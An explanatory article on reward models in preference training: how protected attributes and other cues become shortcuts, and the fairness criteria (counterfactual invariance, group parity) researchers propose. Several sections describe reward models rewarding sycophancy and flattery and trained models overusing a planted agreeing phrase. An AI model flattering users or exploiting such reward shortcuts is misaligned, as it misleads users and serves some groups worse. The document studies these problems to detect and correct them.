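# Protected attributes as shortcuts in reward models, and which fairness criteria the reward should meet

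## How preference training produces a reward, and how a protected attribute becomes a shortcut

A reward model gives numerical scores to a language model's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. The score can come to depend on a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, gender, religion, age or disability for which the law forbids unequal treatment or most people consider it wrong. This can happen without anyone intending it, simply because the attribute was correlated with the answers people preferred in the training data. Researchers disagree about how much this happens in practice and what a fair reward would be.

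### From people's choices to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document but answers questions unreliably, so developers turn it into an assistant through a further stage called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three parts: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training is used for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether advice is tactful or a cover letter is persuasive.

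The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the language model to imitate, then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the judge preferred. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produced one number. Finally, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

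The pairs contain choices and no scores. To get from one to the other, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

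$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice ($y_w$ over $y_l$), averaged over all pairs. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences of reward, and treats the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss. The formula does not include the reasons for a judge's choice, so using any feature of the text that helps to predict the choice lowers the loss.

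The reward model then supplies the target for the language model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, which papers call the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The first term is the average score of the trained model's answers. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the trained model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate, and stops the trained model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

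They also give the exact solution of this problem, which is easiest to read as a statement about two answers to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The trained model's odds between two answers are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap in reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but the formula shows how a weak penalty (a small $\beta$) can magnify a small, steady difference in score.

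Two variants of this procedure matter for fairness. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, which drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on preference pairs. The trained model then has an implicit reward, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is high for answers that training has made more likely. An auditor can compute this reward and examine it much like any other.

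*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the other variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and GRPO weights each answer by its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, so each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt.

### Scores under different prompts share no scale

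Everything in the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between two scores under one prompt. Now add a constant $c(x)$, the prompt offset, to every score under prompt $x$, and choose a different constant for each prompt if you like:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Because the constant cancels, the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of answers within a prompt are the same with or without it, as *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models to select answers across prompts, points out. A reward model outputs a specific number for every prompt and answer, but preference pairs cannot show whether those numbers are too high or too low overall for a given prompt.

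The offset makes no difference to the trained model either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a prompt offset have the same optimal trained model. The formula for the odds shows why, since it contains only the gap. GRPO also removes the offset when it subtracts the group's average. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward so that the contractors' sample answers scored zero on average, but this shifts every reward by the same constant, so the differences in offset between prompts don't change.

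This limits what a simple fairness test can show. Suppose a developer writes two prompts asking how to request a pay rise, one from a woman and one from a man. The prompts are a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ only in the protected attribute they mention. The reward model scores the same bold answer 1.2 under the woman's prompt and 1.9 under the man's. The gap of 0.7 may reflect bias, or it may be pure offset. If it is pure offset, the preference data did not determine it and it will not affect training.

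If a second, cautious answer scores 1.8 under the woman's prompt and 1.1 under the man's, the reward favours caution by 0.6 for the woman and boldness by 0.8 for the man. No choice of offset can account for this reversal, and training on this reward would push the two users' answers in opposite directions. When the prompt contains an attribute, the informative quantity is therefore how much the score gap between the two answers changes from one prompt to the other.

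*Poolwise* points out, however, that the offset affects the loss when a reward model is fitted by regression to ratings on an absolute scale, because that loss penalises scores that are too high or too low overall. Training therefore pulls the offset towards the level of the ratings. Offsets also matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping every answer in a large collection that scores above some cutoff. A group whose prompts happen to have low offsets would then lose more of its answers.

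### Shortcuts, from cows to flattery

The idea of a shortcut comes mostly from work on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which a neural network did well on its test but had learned the wrong thing. One classifier recognised cows on grass but failed when they appeared elsewhere, because it had relied on the grass to predict the label "cow". Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on the share of patients there who had pneumonia.

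Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Both parts of this definition matter for fairness. An ordinary test cannot detect a shortcut, because the test data contain the same coincidence as the training data. A rule also counts as a shortcut only relative to an intended solution. In their toy example, a network distinguishes pictures of stars from pictures of moons by the shape's position, because stars always appeared in the same two corners. Nothing in the training data favours shape over position, and they write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

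Geirhos and colleagues include one case about a protected attribute. Amazon trained a tool on earlier human decisions to pick out strong job candidates from their résumés, and the tool came to prefer men. Removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Such a detail is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without stating it. Geirhos and colleagues add that some, but not all, problems of unfair automated decisions are matters of shortcut learning.

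*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to reward models and proposes a method for removing shortcuts. It separates the features of a prompt and answer that express what people want from those that only accompany it, such as length, an agreeable tone, or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right). If most of the preferred answers in the training data agree with the user, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring agreement highly. The model then misranks pairs in which the better answer disagrees with the user.

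In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced part of reward models' bias toward features such as lists and jargon to the training data. They examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list format, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. They then had a language model rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature (length, list format, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness), and asked both people and reward models to choose. Averaged over the five features, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with the human ones. The human correlation is based on 100 comparisons per feature, with three judges each, so its exact size deserves little weight, and the difference in sign is more interesting.

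Their tests also found that models preferred the list version in 89.5% of cases, compared with 65.5% in the training data. The reward bonus for lists may still be small, because when two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus decides the ranking every time. The formula for the trained model depends on the size of the bonus, and how often a reward model prefers one version is a poor guide to that size.

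Better data have not eliminated the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They kept only questions that the reward model got right unaided, and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models then preferred the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Several of the newer models had become biased against long answers. Their developers had curated the data against wordiness, and the models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

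A reward model can learn to use these cues even when training works correctly, because using them lowers the loss. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove such cues by reweighting the training pairs, notes that they "genuinely predict the chosen response" in the data.

### Where a protected attribute can enter

Length and flattery are visible properties of the answer. A protected attribute can appear in any of four places, and its effect on the Bradley–Terry loss depends on which one.

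The protected attribute can belong to the user or to another person in the prompt. For example, a user might mention being a retired woman, or ask for an assessment of a job application under a name common in one ethnic group. Both answers in a preference pair share the prompt, so the attribute alone cannot predict which one won. The reward model can only learn how the attribute combines with features of the answer, for instance that reassuring answers tended to win when the user was a woman and technical ones when the user was a man. A general rise or fall in the scores of all answers to women's prompts is an offset, which is ambiguous in the ways described above.

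The attribute can also appear in the answer. Two stories about a surgeon may differ in the surgeon's gender, and two shortlists may differ in whom they recommend. Because the loss depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards, the reward model can learn a simple bonus or penalty for the attribute. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so any offset due to the prompt is the same for both and their scores can be compared directly.

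The language variety of a text, such as African American English or the English of someone who learned it as an adult, is also a proxy for race, origin or class. It works like any other fact about the user when it appears in a prompt, and like content when it appears in an answer. Dialect is especially difficult to handle because it overlaps with qualities a reward model is supposed to score. If judges mark down dialect as bad grammar, a single number may both reward good writing and penalize a group of speakers, and it is hard to say which part of it is the shortcut.

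Last, the attribute can enter through the people who judge the answers, even if it doesn't appear in any text. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Even so, two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and none of them were the users who had written the prompts. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, which combines the judges' conflicting preferences and gives a small group of judges little weight. This isn't strictly a shortcut, since the reward model may predict its labels well, but those labels may not reflect the preferences of everyone the model serves. Rewriting the prompt or the answer can't reveal this problem, so finding it requires knowing who the judges were.

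### A reward that looks correct

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs in which the judges always picked the better answer. In each pair, exactly one answer contains a demographic cue, such as a first name common in one ethnic group. The better answer has the cue in 900 pairs, and the worse answer has it in the other 100. The cue has nothing to do with quality, and the two are correlated only by accident of how the data was collected.

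Take a reward model that reads only the cue. It has one number to learn, the bonus $w$ for an answer with the name in it, and its average loss is

$$-0.9 \log \sigma(w) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-w)$$

The loss is smallest at $w = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the model gives a 90% probability to the answer with the cue. At this point the loss is 0.33, down from 0.69 for guessing. The reward model correctly ranks 90% of held-out pairs from the same source. If the name moves to the other answer in every pair while the quality of the answers stays the same, the same reward model correctly ranks 10%.

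Before the reversal, the developer would have seen no sign of a problem. The labels were true, the loss fell as expected, and accuracy on unseen pairs was 90%, well above the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. The reward looked correct because it usually ranked the answers correctly, but it did so for a reason unrelated to their merit. The fall from 90% to 10% is the extreme case of a general pattern described by Ye and colleagues, in which accuracy drops sharply once the accompanying feature no longer appears with the preferred answer.

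Real reward models use more than one feature, which can make the shortcut harder to find. Suppose the model also has a quality feature that favours the better answer in 95% of pairs, with errors unrelated to which answer contains the cue. The loss is now smallest with a weight of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ on quality and the same 2.2 on the cue. Quality outweighs the cue whenever they conflict, so the reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly both before and after the reversal. An accuracy test therefore does not reveal the shortcut, but when two answers are equally good, the one containing the name still scores 2.2 higher. By the formula for the optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 9 at $\beta = 1$ and by 81 at $\beta = 0.5$.

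If the reading of quality is right in only 80% of pairs, its weight drops to about 1.4. The reward then follows the cue whenever the two conflict, so accuracy returns to 90% before the reversal and 10% after it. Shortcuts should therefore do the most damage to rankings where quality is hard to judge, which is also where developers rely on human preferences because no program can check the answer.

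### What there is to settle

It remains to ask whether such shortcuts arise in real reward models, whether they matter once developers train a language model on the scores, and which fairness criteria the reward should meet. The last question is harder than it looks in the example, where the name was chosen to be irrelevant. A user's pregnancy is relevant to advice about medicines, and a user's religion is relevant to advice about fasting. A reward model that ignored these attributes would sometimes score the worse answer higher.

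United States discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, which helps to sort the possible fairness requirements. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a rule which does not mention the attribute still disadvantages one group more than others, without an adequate justification.

A bonus for a name resembles the former, and a penalty on unusual spelling that falls mostly on speakers of one dialect resembles the latter. A requirement aimed at one can leave the other unchanged. For example, forbidding the reward to depend on names does not remove the spelling penalty. Equalising the average score of each group's answers might offset that penalty, but the developer may have to use the attribute to do it. Where the groups' prompts differ, those averages also include prompt offsets that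 the preference data does not determine.

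## The case for a reward that does not react to the attribute

Counterfactual invariance requires a score to stay the same when only a protected attribute changes and the task does not depend on that attribute. A reward model violates this requirement if it favours bold advice for a man asking about a pay rise and cautious advice for a woman asking the same question, and neither user will know what advice the other got.

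The requirement that the reward not react to the attribute comes close to the legal ban on disparate treatment. It also protects individuals, whereas a group's average score can look fair even when the reward model scores some members too high and others too low. The requirement is easy to check because a tester needs only two texts and their scores, and does not have to know which answer is right or who the users are.

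### Counterfactual fairness

The idea is older than reward models. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group:

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

Here $A$ is the protected attribute, $X$ is everything else the decision-maker observes, $U$ stands for background factors that the attribute does not cause, and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision. Both sides describe the same actual person. To compute the right-hand side, an analyst infers $U$ from what is known about the person, sets the attribute to $a'$ in a causal model, and recalculates everything the attribute influences, including the decision.

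An example from Kusner and colleagues shows that leaving out the attribute can cause unfairness. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose aggression $U$ has a variance of 1, half the drivers belong to the group ($A = 1$), the taste for red cars is $X = U + A$, and accident risk equals $U$. An insurer who predicts risk from $X$ alone fits a slope of 0.8, and so rates group members 0.8 higher than equally aggressive drivers outside the group. An insurer who uses both $X$ and $A$ can compute $X - A$, which is exactly $U$, and so gives equally aggressive drivers the same rating. Kusner and colleagues also prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on factors that the attribute does not influence.

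### From people to texts

For most texts nobody has a causal model of the writer. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, therefore changed words instead of identities. They studied classifiers that flag toxic comments, one of which rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They required that

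$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every text $x$ and every version $x'$ made by swapping one identity term for another, where $f$ is the classifier's output and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance.

They compared three remedies. Replacing every identity term with one placeholder cut the average gap on non-toxic comments from 0.140 to zero. Adding a penalty on the difference between the two outputs cut it to 0.002 at the strongest setting, while adding swapped copies of the training texts cut it only to 0.127. None noticeably reduced the classifier's overall ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. However, both example sentences came out 61% likely to be toxic with the placeholder and 14% with the penalty, because invariance requires equal scores but does not determine which score is right.

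Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) gave the general definition of counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would read if some feature $Z$ had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if $f(X(z))$ is the same for every $z$. Usually only one of these texts exists, so they looked for a pattern in ordinary data that every invariant predictor must show, which would let developers penalise departures from it in training. The right penalty, or regulariser, depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

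Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. Suppose a developer wants to predict helpfulness while ignoring whether the review is positive. Book reviews tend to be positive, and book buyers also vote generously. Suppose also that the amount of detail in a review is unrelated to whether it is positive and to how generously its readers vote. A predictor that uses only detail will then give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores, so the penalty should compare all positive reviews with all negative ones. Comparing them only among reviews with many helpful votes would be a mistake, because the positive ones in that group got some of their votes from generous readers and contain less detail on average.

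With film reviews the label causes the text, since a critic's opinion determines what they write. Suppose the developer wants to predict the star rating while ignoring the genre, and fans of romantic comedies rate films more highly. An invariant predictor should then give romantic comedies higher scores on average, because their reviews are more favourable. So the penalty should compare genres only among reviews with the same rating. The condition is $f(X) \perp Z$ for the helpfulness votes and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ for the star ratings, where $Y$ is the label and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

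Veitch and colleagues found that the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did, on clothing reviews in which the label caused the text. Preference judges read the answers before choosing, which suggests that the unconditional comparison is the right one. But if the correlation comes from how developers selected pairs for the dataset, and the attribute doesn't really affect the judges' choice, the theory supports comparisons within each label instead. A developer may not know which case applies.

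Their work also gives developers who care only about accuracy a reason to want invariance. When the correlation between label and attribute changed between training and testing, predictors with the matching penalty kept more of their accuracy than ordinary predictors, which in one test did worse than chance. Invariance does reduce accuracy somewhat on data like the training data, and it sometimes removes information that is useful everywhere. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, and an invariant predictor has to ignore the detail that comes from enthusiasm.

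### Two swap tests

A tester can swap the attribute in either the prompt or the answer given to a reward model. A prompt swap measures $r(x,y) - r(x',y)$, the difference in reward for the same answer under two prompts. An answer swap measures $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, the difference between two versions of an answer under one prompt. The prompt offset adds $c(x) - c(x')$ to the first difference but cancels in the second, so the two tests are not interchangeable, although people often treat them that way.

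A prompt swap is therefore informative only when the tester repeats it on several answers and looks at how much the score difference varies. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with Skywork, an openly available reward model, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "black" or "white", or "female" or "male", and for which the attribute should not matter. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the answers with no demographic words to swap and scored each one under both prompts.

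The same answer scored 0.243 higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The racial gap depended on which prompt the answer was written for. It was 0.331 for answers written for the white prompt and 0.153 for answers written for the black prompt. Demir and colleagues split this gap into a constant of about 0.24, which cancels when GRPO compares answers to one prompt, and a bonus of about 0.09 when an answer is scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender the bonus was about 0.15. The bonus does not cancel, and they then tried to counteract it in training.

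The offset is ambiguous because developers usually collect comparisons only between answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, explains that scores are comparable only between items that training comparisons connect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not limit comparisons to answers under the same prompt. If judges compared enough answers across men's and women's prompts, the offset would become meaningful, and a constant gap in a prompt swap could be evidence of bias.

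An answer swap avoids the offset, so training can act on any gap it finds. Demir and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues (2025) that compared otherwise identical answers with and without an opening such as "I am a woman." The test makes sense only if the prompt leaves the attribute open. When the prompt says that a patient is a woman, an answer that calls the patient "he" deserves a lower score. An answer swap also does not show how the reward treats different users, because a reward model can score stories about male and female surgeons equally and still favour cautious advice for women.

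### Penalising dependence on the attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turned the approach of Veitch and colleagues into a way of training reward models, which they call causal reward modelling. The developer first sorts the training texts into bins by the attribute they mention. The reward model converts each prompt and answer into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which it computes the score. For every two bins, the training procedure measures how differently these representations are distributed, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD takes a family of smooth functions, finds the one whose average differs most between the two bins, and reports that difference. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The sum over all pairs of bins joins the Bradley–Terry loss:

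$$\mathcal{L}(r) + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m, P_{m'}\big)$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A conditional version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

They first tried both versions on a planted shortcut, adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. After ordinary training, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. The conditional penalty's larger effect fits the theory, because the researchers fixed the labels first and then placed the phrase according to them.

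For the discrimination experiment, they selected 35,567 examples containing demographic keywords from a public preference dataset and sorted them into 60 bins (four age groups, three genders and five races). They trained language models on the resulting rewards and tested them on DiscrimEval, Anthropic's set of 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. One version of the test states the person's age, race and gender, while the other gives an age and a name that suggests race and gender. The figures below estimate how strongly each attribute affects the decision, and lower is better.

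| Reward used in training | Attributes stated, average | Name version: gender | Name version: race | Name version: age | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

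The unconditional penalty cut the overall figure from 0.121 to 0.058, with little effect on general answer quality as judged by GPT-4. Most of the improvement came from age, which the name version still states explicitly. The effect of gender fell considerably, but the effect of race barely changed (0.230 to 0.213), and the conditional penalty made the effect of gender worse. The figures have no error margins. They also describe the trained models, so they are only indirect evidence that the reward became invariant. The bins were also crude. "Gay" and "lesbian" counted as non-binary gender, and a keyword such as "old" or "white" can describe a house rather than a person.

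A deeper limitation, which Veitch and colleagues acknowledge, is that the statistical condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model gives cautious answers a score of 1 and bold answers a score of 0 on women's prompts, and does the reverse on men's. If each group has equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so a penalty on differences between the distributions is zero. Training on this reward would still make answers to women more cautious and answers to men bolder. The reward model can also reduce such a penalty just by shifting one group's offsets, which has no effect on the model trained on the reward.

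### A kernel method aimed at length and flattery

The method of Ye and colleagues compares the two answers within a preference pair. It first measures each answer's shortcut features. A program counts characters and measures the variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. A kernel, which is a function that measures similarity, then gives each pair a value $K$, close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. The loss becomes

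$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 R$$

averaged over pairs. Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ demands a larger lead when the answers are alike in length and flattery, so training puts more weight on pairs in which those features cannot explain the judge's choice. The second term, $R$, adds up the squared correlations between the scores and each shortcut feature across a batch of examples. Both weights stay at or below 0.1, so the pressure is mild.

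Ye and colleagues report that their reward model reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model. Its scores became almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy, the attributes they targeted. The experiments did not include race, gender or any other protected attribute.

Extending the method to protected attributes looks feasible when the attribute appears in the answer, because the two answers can then differ in it. If the attribute appears in the prompt, both answers share it, so that feature's part of $K$ is the same for every pair and cannot single out the informative pairs. The correlation term would only push the average scores for men's and women's prompts together, which the reward model can achieve by changing offsets.

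### What a swapped word leaves in place

Replacing "woman" with "man" does not change the user's name, dialect, job or history. Demir and colleagues' swapping rules leave names alone, and they also change words that refer to bystanders. One substitution is not always enough. In an example from Garg and colleagues, turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple" requires changing the place of worship as well as the religious group. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) partly addresses this by replacing several identity terms at once. A language model could rewrite the whole text, but Demir and colleagues warn that it might introduce unintended demographic changes.

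A model trained to ignore one set of words may still react to others. When Garg and colleagues trained on 35 identity terms and tested on held-out terms, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076 at best. Wang and colleagues' results for gender are more encouraging, since the effect of gendered names fell from 0.181 to 0.070 even though their keyword lists contained no personal names.

The proxy objection is more serious. A reward model could ignore every identity word and still mark down grammar typical of African American English, so it would pass every word-swap test while scoring many Black users' texts lower. This objection applies only to the word-level version of the requirement, because counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues fully define it forbids such a reward. Dialect is partly a consequence of race, like the taste for red cars in the insurance example, so changing race in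 the causal model would change the dialect and then the score.

But the full version is very hard to meet. A person's vocabulary, interests and circumstances may all be shaped partly by race or gender, and a reward that could use none of them would have little to base a score on. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some causal paths and forbid others. A developer might let dialect affect the score when the user has asked for proofreading into standard English, but not when the user has asked about chest pain. Data cannot determine which paths to permit. The word swap is still useful because it can reveal failures, but it cannot prove that a reward model has none. Garg and colleagues present it only as a way to find some of the problems.

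### Whether race and gender can vary alone

Some critics reject changing race or sex while holding everything else fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap vanished when men and women were compared within departments. A causal analyst would treat sex as a trait that causes the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many such "effects" are part of what it means to be a woman in that society. Without them, they argue, sex is only a bodily feature and not the social category that makes sex discrimination wrong.

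Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that the comparison is vague. They imagine Nora, a Latina woman who is refused a loan, and ask what she would be like if she were not Latina. She might have the same income and a different neighbourhood, or the reverse, and whether she would have got the loan can depend on which version the analyst picks.

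According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. That deals with a practical difficulty, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that there is no separate thing to manipulate. Garg and colleagues have a better reply, that they change words in a text and not anyone's identity. A reward model's input is a text, and a word in it can change while the rest stays fixed. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models by arguing that they expose the assumptions behind a notion of fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart also want those assumptions made explicit.

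The objection keeps some force when people decide which texts should score the same. Swapping an identity term can change what a text means, since "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. When Garg and colleagues trained their classifier with the strongest penalty, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, an author judged that swapping the identity term should have changed the verdict. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts and decided that 1,737 should receive the same response, 379 required different ones, and 466 could go either way. They describe these labels as resting on "contestable normative claims". To decide that a pair should receive the same response, someone has to judge what race or gender means in that request, and swapping words had seemed to avoid such judgments.

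## The case for equal reward quality across groups

A word swap works only when a text contains a word to swap, and people rarely tell a language model their race or gender. Different groups also tend to ask for different kinds of help. According to Quartz, an OpenAI study found that ChatGPT users with typically female first names were more likely than others to ask for help with writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that, at work, managers often use ChatGPT for writing and people in computing jobs often use it for technical help. A reward model that scores code accurately but cover letters poorly would therefore serve some groups worse than others, even if it gave both texts in every counterfactual pair the same score.

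Group parity requires a statistic of the reward, such as its mean score or its ranking accuracy, to be equal across groups. It compares the requests each group really makes, so nobody has to imagine the same request coming from a different person. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue for group parity on these grounds in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They add that a model can pass swap tests by ignoring protected attributes, which they consider a weaker kind of fairness. Their concern is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

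In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reward model's accuracy can differ between groups. They grouped users by taste rather than demographics and trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices. On one benchmark, it ranked 88% of the majority's pairs correctly and 57% of the minority's. On another, which covers different styles of answer, the figures were 79% and 31%, so it did worse than random guessing for the minority. Overall accuracy was still 83% and 72%, because the minorities supplied only about 15% of the test cases. Two methods that adapt the reward to each user did little or no better for the minorities, but a third ranked about 70% of their pairs correctly on both benchmarks.

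A word swap could not have found this problem, because the texts contained no mention of a user's group. These minorities may not match any race or gender, so the result shows only what can happen to a small group with distinctive preferences. Whether it happens to a protected group depends on how distinctive its preferences are.

### What should be equal

Researchers who want parity disagree about the quantity to equalise. Song and colleagues choose the mean score. For any two groups $g$ and $g'$, they require

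$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid G=g\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid G=g'\big]\Big|\le\epsilon$$

where $G$ is the group, $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, and each average runs over that group's own prompts, with answers of equal true quality. They call this demographic parity.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, start from preference pairs instead. They take the probability that the reward gives to the judge's actual choice, average it within each group, and look for the largest difference between groups:

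$$q_g=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\mid G=g\big],\qquad \Delta=\max_{g,\,g'}\,|q_g-q_{g'}|$$

Song and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both call their criterion "demographic parity", but they measure different quantities. Adding 5 to every score on women's prompts would change the gap in mean scores by 5 but leave Choi and colleagues' gap unchanged, because the added 5 cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Scoring women's answers at random, with the same mean as men's, would make the mean scores match, but the reward would predict women's choices no better than chance. Below, "mean-score parity" refers to Song and colleagues' criterion and "probability parity" to Choi and colleagues'.

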